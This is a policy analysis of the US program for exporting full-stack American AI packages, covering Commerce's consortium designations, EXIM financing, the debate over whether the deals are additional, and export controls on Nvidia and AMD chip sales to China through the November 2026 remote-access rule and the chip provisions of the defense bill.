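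The hardware falls $3 million short of the 51% presumption. The consortium could replace $3 million of foreign equipment with American equipment of equal value. If it kept everything, it would need to add about $6.1 million of American equipment, because each purchase also raises the total from which Commerce calculates the share ($54.1 million out of $106.1 million is 51%). It could also submit the package unchanged and argue that the deal serves the national interest. Commerce might approve it, refuse it or ask for changes.

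The French developer does not meet the American ownership requirement, but the package can still qualify because the model is open-weight and the American firm handles deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. That firm must be at least 51% American-owned and have no ownership from a country of concern. If the French developer kept its weights private, the model could enter the program only if Commerce named the developer a national champion, and then only in a package for France.

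If the consortium replaced the French model with a Chinese open-weight model and changed nothing else, Commerce would not designate the package. Raising the US hardware share to 90% would not help, nor would having the American firm inspect the model and run it on its own machines. The consortium would have to change the model and apply again. The call has no rule for a model that an American company has made by further training a Chinese one. This is a significant gap because anyone can build on published weights.

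The two versions could run on identical chips and give Indonesian hospitals a similar service. Commerce's rule distinguishes them by where the developer comes from, in line with the order's aim of reducing dependence on adversaries' AI. The rule is about market share. Barring the Chinese model from a package stops the US government from helping it spread, but does not slow its development, since its developer has already published it.

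### What designation provides

A proposal that meets the eligibility rules goes to a "national interest determination". Commerce first checks whether the application is complete, then reviews it with the other departments, considering compliance with the rules, the aims of Executive Order 14320, national security, and cybersecurity. The International Trade Administration set no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. CyberScoop noted that the notice appeared to give officials wide latitude to define the national interest.

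A successful package is "designated" and added to a list that American commercial officials show to foreign governments and companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page groups the benefits under advocacy, export licensing and finance. Officials can introduce the companies to foreign ministers, promote them at events, process their license applications sooner and refer them to federal lenders ahead of others. Under the call, officials will provide "one or more" of these benefits when they judge them to be in the American interest, so different consortia may receive different benefits.

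Designation does not guarantee a license, a loan, insurance, or any particular form of advocacy. A foreign buyer can still choose another supplier, and Commerce can still support a rival consortium or an American company outside the program. The companies remain subject to antitrust law. EXIM and the other agencies still apply their own lending standards, so Commerce cannot use designation to make them finance a buyer that is unlikely to repay.

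Quicker licensing may be the program's most useful benefit. Microsoft's long wait for licenses to supply G42 showed how much licensing can delay a project. Priority moves a company up the queue, but BIS can still deny its license application.

Licensing became more important in the week Commerce designated the first packages. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion there. Several are the kind of market where American and Chinese suppliers compete. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they meet certain reporting requirements.

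In these five countries, the rule makes the ownership that Kratsios had promised buyers harder to arrange than renting from an American owner. In the invented Indonesian example, the American cloud company could import the chips for its own data center under the exemption, while an Indonesian company that wanted to own the same chips would need a license. A designated package would at least get priority in the license queue.

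### The first 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline of June 30, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, Commerce designated a first group of 33 packages, or 42% of the applications. This is not a final acceptance rate, because companies that Commerce turns down can revise their proposals and try again.

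The 33 packages have 19 anchor companies because several companies lead more than one package. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported that the anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Some of the leaders are from outside the chip and model businesses. Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity, Snowflake sells data systems, and Salesforce, which leads another consortium, sells business software.

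The Salesforce package is one example of what officials accept as a full stack. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, described a package that runs on Salesforce's cloud system, which uses American infrastructure, and manages data with its Informatica software. Customers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, based on models from Salesforce and other companies. Buyers of such a package mostly get software and access to computers that somebody else operates, so they don't need to build a giant data center. Commerce had said in the call that it would interpret the five layers "expansively" to allow products that customers could actually use.

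Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The rules favor such companies because an anchor needs experience abroad and the capacity to manage work in several countries. Smaller companies can join as members, and a small American exporter with enough experience can lead a team. But assembling all five layers takes time and money, and Commerce does not reimburse companies for preparing a proposal.

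The menu arrived much later than Commerce had planned. The call set a target of 14 business days to check that an application was complete and another 60 calendar days to decide on it. A complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 19. Commerce had said it would consider applications as they came in, so one filed on April 1 could have had an answer in June.

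| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Program established | Within 90 days of July 23, 2025 | October 21, 2025, with a website and a request for comments |
| On-demand applications open | April 1, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| Decision on a complete application filed on June 30 | About September 19, 2026 | November 16, 2026, for the first 33 |
| First approved consortium | By the end of September 2026 | November 16, 2026 |

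Even the latest applicants waited about eight weeks beyond the 60-day target. The target was never binding, and the 60 days begin only when an application is complete, so requests for more information could explain some of the delay. Still, it took almost 16 months to get from the order to the first menu. Officials had justified the program by the need to reach foreign markets before Chinese suppliers did, and delays this long undermine that purpose. American companies could keep selling abroad in the meantime, so how much the delay matters depends on whether they needed the program.

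### Federal finance

EXIM began ExportAI, an AI initiative, on May 21, 2026. EXIM (2026) promised "potentially billions" in financing and said it would replace some administrative procedures with simpler statements from exporters. It did not name a borrower or a transaction. The initiative later became ExportSI, in line with the government's new name for AI.

EXIM supports exports by lending money or sharing risk. For purchases such as a cloud system or cybersecurity tools, it can insure the seller or guarantee repayment of a medium-term loan. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) explained that a data center that takes years to pay for itself may suit a direct loan or a long-term guarantee. If an Indonesian hospital group buys a $20 million system with a bank loan that EXIM guarantees, the bank can charge less interest because the US government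 would bear much of the loss from a default.

Commerce has to approve the export license for sensitive items such as advanced Nvidia chips before EXIM can close the financing, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters. EXIM normally ties its support to the American content of an export, but it offers more flexible content requirements for AI exports that Commerce has designated, including finance for some foreign parts of a project. This could matter a lot for AI hardware, because many important suppliers are Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch.

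EXIM can lend about $101 billion more before it reaches its legal limit. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, using figures from the Institute for Progress, put that limit at $135 billion and EXIM's outstanding loans at roughly $34.1 billion. The unused capacity equals about one seventh of the nearly $700 billion in infrastructure spending that Kratsios cited for 2026.

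The comparison overstates how much EXIM could put toward AI, since its unused capacity has to serve every American export industry, including aircraft and locomotives. But it also understates the bank's importance, because much of the private spending is on data centers in the United States, and a guarantee can bring in private lenders who would otherwise stay out. Microsoft has little need of a government loan to build abroad, but a modest guarantee could decide whether a public utility in a poor country buys at all, since few banks may be willing to lend to it on reasonable terms.

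EXIM approved a deal of that kind in August 2025, two months before Commerce launched the program. It backed a national data center in Côte d'Ivoire with a $66 million guarantee. EXIM (2025) identified the exporter as Cybastion, a small business in Washington, and presented the deal as part of an effort to counter Chinese influence. The guarantee supports a project in a country where Western finance is harder to find, but it is less than a tenth of one percent of the bank's unused capacity.

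The designations of November 2026 are a much earlier stage of business. A designated consortium has access to government support but, as IANS pointed out, has not won an export contract. Adding up the advertised value of the 33 packages would therefore not measure exports. The useful figures would be signed contracts, loans and chips delivered, along with a record of what federal agencies did to make each deal possible.

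### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The main criticism of the program is about additionality, or whether government support leads to deals that would not have happened otherwise. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits its Advocacy Center with more than $383 billion in deals since Trump returned to office, over five times the total for the same period under Biden. This total, which is not limited to AI, counts the deals that officials supported and does not show how many would have happened anyway. If 80% of the deals by value would have happened anyway, the government's contribution would be about $77 billion. If 95% would have, it would be about $19 billion.

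Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* accepts the aim of competing with China abroad but argues that the program could claim credit for sales American firms would have made anyway. It objects that Commerce did not list target countries, left "national interest" undefined and explained its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. Companies choose the markets themselves and then tell the government why those markets matter. The article recommends that Commerce concentrate on large swing states and require each applicant to identify the specific obstacle blocking a deal and explain how federal help would remove it.

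The criticism is right about the list but gives too little weight to the rules on markets. The call gives a general preference to markets with proven demand where a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and where American engagement "can materially influence decisions", which is close to an additionality test. A proposal for Indonesia that showed that a ministry was undecided between Microsoft and Huawei would have a stronger case than a proposal for a Canadian bank that already uses Microsoft.

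The preference is weak, however. It applies only "generally", and Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market if it finds that doing so is in the national interest. A consortium may also offer its package to the whole world, in which case the preference hardly restricts it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's later *FAQs* list reasons the department might refuse a proposal, including failure to meet the ownership rules and a criminal export-control investigation of someone connected with a consortium member. These reasons do not help much in choosing between two good proposals, such as one for Vietnam and one for Australia.

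Pre-set packages are also hard to test for additionality for a more basic reason. Officials can test whether government help changed a deal only if there is a specific deal, with a buyer, a price and an obstacle, and a pre-set consortium does not have to name a buyer. When Commerce designated the Salesforce package, it could judge the companies, their products and their security, but not whether a future customer would have bought from Salesforce anyway. Officials make that judgment later, when they decide which sales deserve an ambassador's time, a quick license or a loan.

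Just Security criticized the program using the example of an AI data center in South Korea. On March 16, 2026, the retail group Shinsegae and the American company Reflection AI signed a memorandum of understanding for a 250-megawatt facility, which they said would be the country's largest. Reflection would provide models, engineering and chips bought from Nvidia, and Shinsegae would provide the site, power, permits and financing. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) called the project the first partnership under the export program and reported that the two companies planned to form a joint venture by the end of 2026.

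South Korea is a democracy, a US treaty ally and already a good customer. NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* describes the company's partnerships there, including a joint research laboratory with a leading Korean university. The country therefore seems unlikely to choose a Chinese stack. The Korean partner was also responsible for the financing, so the project didn't need the most obvious form of federal help. This makes the criticism persuasive for this project, but not conclusive. Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI* reported that Howard Lutnick publicly promised help. Because Shinsegae is mainly a retailer and Reflection is a young company, that promise may have reassured the two companies or their lenders.

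The Korean project is weaker evidence about the selection process. The companies signed their memorandum 16 days before Commerce opened the call and eight months before it designated any package. They could present their plan as part of the program without meeting the hardware, model and market rules. The case shows that officials were willing to attach the program's name to a sale in a friendly market, but not how they later judged the 78 applications. Because the buyer was a close ally, the sale also does not help determine whether the aim was sales or a democratic coalition.

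The best argument for the program is that it could lead countries to adopt American AI sooner, even when it does not change which supplier they eventually choose. An inexperienced buyer may struggle to combine chips, a model, security and applications from separate companies. Just Security concedes that a complete package could help such a buyer and compete directly with the complete packages Chinese firms offer. If a ministry buys in 2027 instead of 2029, it may train its staff and build its services on American systems before a Chinese competitor arrives. Listing a package also costs the government little compared with a subsidy, so the program might be worthwhile even if it produces few additional sales.

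Another defense is that foreign governments sometimes want things only Washington can provide, such as a license, a security assurance or evidence that a purchase fits into wider relations with the United States. EXIM itself calls American companies "by far the dominant players" in exporting AI hardware. Their position makes general promotion less necessary, but the government can still help with specific obstacles that good products cannot overcome.

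The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the program, says three decisions will determine how it develops: which countries to partner with first, which packages to favor, and how to promote them. It also recommended counting cloud services that American companies operate abroad as exports under the program. The call allows for this by asking applicants to describe any cloud arrangements, but it lets the companies choose the countries.

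Choosing contested markets would also create problems. Some of the deals that most need government help are ones that private investors avoided for good commercial reasons, and a ministry can end up with an expensive data center that few people use. Swing states are also the buyers most likely to want suppliers from both sides, and they may see an official American package as a step toward dependence. Just Security acknowledges both problems. An official who wanted only successful projects would tend to choose countries like South Korea, where customers are rich and the electricity is reliable.

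The on-demand applications that opened on November 30 give Commerce a better chance to judge whether its help makes a difference, because each consortium applies with a specific deal. Officials can ask what is holding up the deal and whether a Chinese supplier is a serious alternative. If applicants must state the obstacle in writing before they receive help, Commerce can check a year later whether the help removed it. Officials could then easily distinguish a sale that was waiting for an export license from one whose buyer had already agreed to pay.

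## Export controls: what has been withheld from China and what has been sold

Licensing decisions on Chinese companies' orders show how far officials acted on the AI Action Plan's aim of denying adversaries advanced compute. Officials have been stricter about chips that Chinese companies might obtain through other countries than about chips sold directly to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. It divided the world into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explained. A few close allies could buy advanced chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. All other countries could make most purchases but faced limits on large computing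 clusters.

A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, each year without a license. Each country in the group could receive the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Cloud companies that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed these caps, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models.

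The rule has come closer to the coalition-lead logic than any other American policy. It would have kept the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, denied chips to China, and offered the countries in between more chips in return for commitments. But the top group left out democracies such as Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, and India was in the middle group. Countries in the middle group could earn a higher cap but had no path to the top group.

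Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026. For those 18 months, the administration had rejected the old framework without replacing it. Older controls on China and some other countries still applied, and the administration negotiated large chip allotments with individual Gulf governments.

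The Carnegie Endowment had warned against imposing controls on one smuggling hotspot after another. It predicted that smugglers would move on, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS named four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil as having a higher risk of diversion. That fits the prediction, although BIS described a risk and did not publish a count of smuggled chips.

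### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the limits that the Biden administration had set for Chinese buyers. In April 2025, while the future of the Diffusion Rule was still undecided, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell even this chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July, the same month as the AI Action Plan, the administration reversed itself and said that it would grant licenses.

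In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. This was an unusual condition for a security license, because the payment does not reduce any security risk the chips pose. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its officials are supposed to screen.

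The payment was small because H20 sales were small. Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that August, though its data center revenue still grew 56% from a year earlier to $41.1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia told investors that the H20 brought in only about $50 million in the next quarter, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million. Washington had lifted its ban on the chip, but Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from buying it.

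### The H200: approvals and deliveries

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400. The permission did not cover Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

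The government's share rose to 25%. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so that Washington could collect a tariff on them. Washington probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Until January 2026, officials reviewed export applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that they would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. A BIS rule issued that month had them consider each application on its merits if the exporter met additional national security requirements.

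The best figures on what followed come from licensing records that Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, published on November 19, 2026. The government normally keeps such records confidential. They run from December 2025 through May 2026 and cover both the H200 and AMD's MI325X, a comparable chip. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales.

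| Stage | Chips | Share of request |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 100% |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | 26% |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026 ($2.4 billion) | About 80,000, if each cost $30,000 | About 2% |

The last row is a rough estimate. Nvidia reported the value of its sales, not the number of chips, so the row relies on an assumed price per chip. It also leaves out AMD and the few H200s that arrived earlier. The estimate is consistent with a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

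The approvals are better evidence of policy than the deliveries. Under the Diffusion Rule, India could have received 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years without a government agreement, not counting what trusted cloud companies installed there. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, with more memory, so BIS approved over 17 times India's three-year cap for China in six months. The 150,000 chips it approved for Tencent alone were three times the cap. These approvals are hard to reconcile with a strategy of giving democracies better access than their rivals.

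Four companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, account for 272,000 of the approved AI chips, or 31%. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, went beyond the records when he told Reuters that more than 30% of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). McGuire also questioned how seriously Commerce reviewed the applications, which remains a fair question for Tencent, the largest of the four, because it had been on the list since January 2025.

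Beijing was the main obstacle to deliveries. By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but no chips had arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described scrutiny from both governments that month.

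China began to loosen its import block in August, when ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

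In its August 2026 results, Nvidia assumed no data center compute revenue from China for the following quarter, as it had in its outlook at the start of its fiscal year. It made this forecast even though the first H200 chips had shipped (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter. A 25% tariff on the full amount would have come to $600 million.

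The sales stopped almost as soon as they became substantial. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after reports of an affair with the head of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia also created a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

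As of early December 2026, China receives few advanced American chips through legal sales, but US export controls are only a small part of the reason. The January rule still lets companies apply to sell H200s. Beijing kept most of the approved chips out, and Nvidia later decided to stop selling. AMD has said only that it complies with export laws. If Nvidia's board changed its mind and Beijing agreed, the trade could resume without a new US policy decision.

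### Does selling chips to China protect the lead or shrink it?

David Sacks and Nvidia argued that selling chips to China would help the United States stay ahead. In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Most AI developers write programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. Sacks and Nvidia said that a Chinese laboratory that switches to Huawei must rewrite and test a lot of code, and then has less reason to return. They also said that every order Nvidia wins is one Huawei loses, which leaves Huawei less to spend on its next chip.

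Amodei and many security analysts think chips are the main thing Chinese developers lack, since China already has capable researchers, plenty of electricity and access to published methods. They also expect Beijing to support Huawei whatever Washington does, because no Chinese government would let its AI industry depend on a rival that could cut it off. On this view, the United States would give up compute by selling chips to China and get little lasting Chinese dependence on American technology in return.

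The central disagreement is whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese developers want 3 million chips this year and Chinese factories can make 1 million of equal quality. If Nvidia sells them 500,000, Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they can make and lose no revenue, while Chinese developers have 50% more compute than Chinese chips alone would provide. Nvidia would start taking customers from Huawei only after selling about 2 million chips, and by then Chinese developers would have three times as much compute as Chinese chips alone would provide.

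China's chip shortage is so large that American exports would take customers from Huawei only at volumes that would give up most of the American advantage. This argument for exports becomes stronger as Chinese production grows, because domestic and imported chips then compete for the same customers. The software argument doesn't require such large volumes, since even a modest number of Nvidia chips might keep a laboratory writing CUDA code. But a laboratory can use Nvidia chips while preparing to use Huawei's, and it has a strong reason to do so if it fears a future ban.

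| Question | Supporters of sales expect | Opponents expect | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Beijing accept American chips? | Dependence on them will continue | Beijing will limit it | Beijing blocked imports, then let in small numbers |
| Will sales hurt Chinese chipmakers? | Yes, by taking their customers | No, because they can sell all they make | Chinese chips gained ground, but few H200s arrived to compete |
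| Are Chinese developers short of compute? | Less important than which technology they use | Yes, severely | Requests for 3.4 million chips, and continued smuggling and remote use |
| What happens to the American lead? | It lasts because China builds on American technology | It shrinks as Chinese training runs grow | No real test, because few chips were delivered |

Beijing's conduct is the clearest evidence against the case for sales. Howard Lutnick hoped to get Chinese developers addicted to the American stack, but that depended on their government allowing it. Officials in Beijing held up the H20 and then the H200 for months after Washington had approved them, then let companies use American chips mostly outside the mainland. Chips used abroad could train Chinese models, if they had electricity, while Huawei kept its home market, which would be close to the worst combination for the United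 States.

The same conduct is also a problem for a strong version of Amodei's view. If compute were scarce enough to decide the race, Beijing would have had good reason to take every chip it could get. It apparently thought protecting its chipmakers was worth slowing its developers for a year or two. Chinese companies could also get American chips through foreign data centers and smuggling, which may have made the choice easier.

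The rise of Chinese chips is harder to interpret. James said Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the market by the time the H200 arrived. Nvidia could reply that it had warned Huawei would take its customers if Washington kept it out of China. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in August 2025 that American restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China". Opponents of sales would reply that Beijing was determined to replace American chips in any case. Huawei would gain while imports were low under either explanation, so its gains don't show which is right. A useful test would require a long period in which Chinese companies could buy American chips freely, and there has been none since the controls began.

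The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest strong demand but may exaggerate it, because a seller that expects partial approval has reason to ask for more than it needs. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, and the requests reached that scale. Approvals came to about a quarter of the chips requested, and deliveries so far fall far short of millions.

### The November 2026 remote-access rule

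A ban on shipments to China does little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Malaysia. BIS had allowed this for years, advising in 2009 and reaffirming in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made more sense when few people expected anyone to train militarily important models on rented computers.

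The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will supply a significant volume of compute to a Chinese company. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, such as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore.

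"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 units each. A Chinese start-up could still rent a few hundred chips to adapt an existing model, but not the thousands it would need to train a leading one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. ByteDance could rent a large cluster abroad to rank videos, but not to train a new language model. BIS may find it hard to tell these uses apart, because the same chips can do both.

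The rule still applies after chips are sold. If a data center bought chips to serve local customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a license. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future purchases. Owners and exporters must also investigate who owns their customers.

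The same rule requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt only from this requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a license if it plans to rent a significant volume of compute to a Chinese developer.

| Data center and customers | License for the chips? |
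|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia, serving Malaysian hospitals | No, if it files the required reports |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, serving the same hospitals | Yes, because of the country |
| Japanese company in Malaysia, serving the same hospitals | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia, renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
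| Norwegian company in Norway, renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |

This is the strongest step the administration has taken to withhold technology from China. It closes a route that Chinese companies were using to train their best models, and it tightens the terms on which foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Its effect still depends on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case rather than presume denial, so it could approve the rentals that the rule appears to stop. The knowledge requirement also leaves some room for evasion, since a Chinese customer can hide behind a front company. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

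The rule burdens buyers in the markets that export promotion is supposed to win. For example, a Malaysian company might want to build a data center with 5,000 H200s and rent 2,000 to a Chinese developer and 3,000 to banks, hospitals and ministries in the region. Before the rule, it could have signed both kinds of contract. Now it needs a license for the chips because they are going to Malaysia, and the Chinese contract triggers the second requirement because it covers far more than 760 chips. If BIS refuses that contract, the company loses 40% of its planned business. Its bank may then decline to lend, in which case the hospitals would also lose a supplier of American AI.

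The company could give up the Chinese customer and apply again, but it would still have to wait for a license, while an American cloud company nearby would not. It could also turn to Huawei, which does not need Washington's permission to ship its own chips. Executive Order 14320 was meant to prevent that outcome. Huawei might have few chips to spare, however, while Chinese demand is so high.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a coalition. Japan is a treaty ally whose companies make equipment the chip supply chain depends on, yet a Japanese company building in Malaysia gets worse terms than an American one. The distinction is easier to defend on enforcement grounds, since American courts and regulators have direct power over American companies. It also gives American cloud providers a commercial advantage.

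How much the rule hinders exports will depend mostly on how quickly BIS processes license applications, because a year's wait can end a project that a month's wait would only delay. The rule also lets the secretary of commerce add countries to the list of five, so buyers in Vietnam or India have to plan for the possibility that their next shipment will need a license too. The US still had good reason to act, because a Malaysian data center that mostly trains Chinese models would on balance weaken the coalition's lead, even though it would count as an American sale in the trade statistics.

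The origin of the rule suggests that the administration was divided. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually announce that others wrote its regulation. Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, had argued the year before for selling chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the rule came days after Huang's resignation, and that Megaspeed had reportedly made $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. Commerce put the rule into force without the usual public comment period. Officials may have been preparing it for months, but the scandal made the existing gap much harder to defend.

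### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. Members tried again in 2026 with three bills. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the main one into the Senate's version of the defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

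Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described what the bills contained in early December:

| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad |
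| Chip Security Act | Directs Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron; gives partner countries 150 days to align their own controls |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would still let Commerce approve H200 sales one by one, but Congress would learn of them in time to object. The public learned of the 879,868 approvals only through a committee chairman's disclosure. A president can change chip export policy without Congress, and Trump did so for both the H20 and the H200 within a year. The bill would write the Blackwell policy into law, so that only Congress could change it.

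The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, which neither licenses nor sales bans can stop on their own. Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia has already moved partway toward the bill, announcing on November 30 that smaller specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

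The MATCH Act may do the most to preserve a long lead, because a country that cannot make advanced chips stays dependent on buying or smuggling them. It would also require the most from allies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML and similar companies could ask the United States for permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands might resist new equipment controls if Washington treated allies badly on chips. The 150 days give them time to adopt the controls themselves, but Washington would still choose the policy.

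Beijing denounced US chip curbs in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tiahrt argued that the defense bill should pass without provisions that could harm the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats wanted the opposite, and used Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

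By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The fate of the chip measures was still uncertain on November 10, when Deccan Chronicle reported that all three might be included in the final text (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

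The Nvidia scandal greatly improved the chip measures' chances. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed and that they could release the full bill within days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have no choice but to bargain. As of December 4, both chambers still had to pass the final bill and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

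## Agreements between governments: who was let into the coalition, and on what terms

The AI Action Plan invited every willing country into "America's AI alliance". The agreements that followed are evidence of whom Washington accepted and what it asked for. Export licenses are the firmest of these commitments. A preliminary agreement on future numbers commits the US government to much less, and a declaration of shared principles to almost nothing.

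The three Gulf monarchies that Trump visited in May 2025 got licenses and large chip allotments, while the democracies mostly signed declarations and memoranda. Export rules partly explain the difference. Since 2023 American exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, but not to Britain, Japan or South Korea. Only countries subject to the license requirement need a chip agreement, so a large allotment doesn't prove that Washington prefers the Gulf to Japan.

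### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

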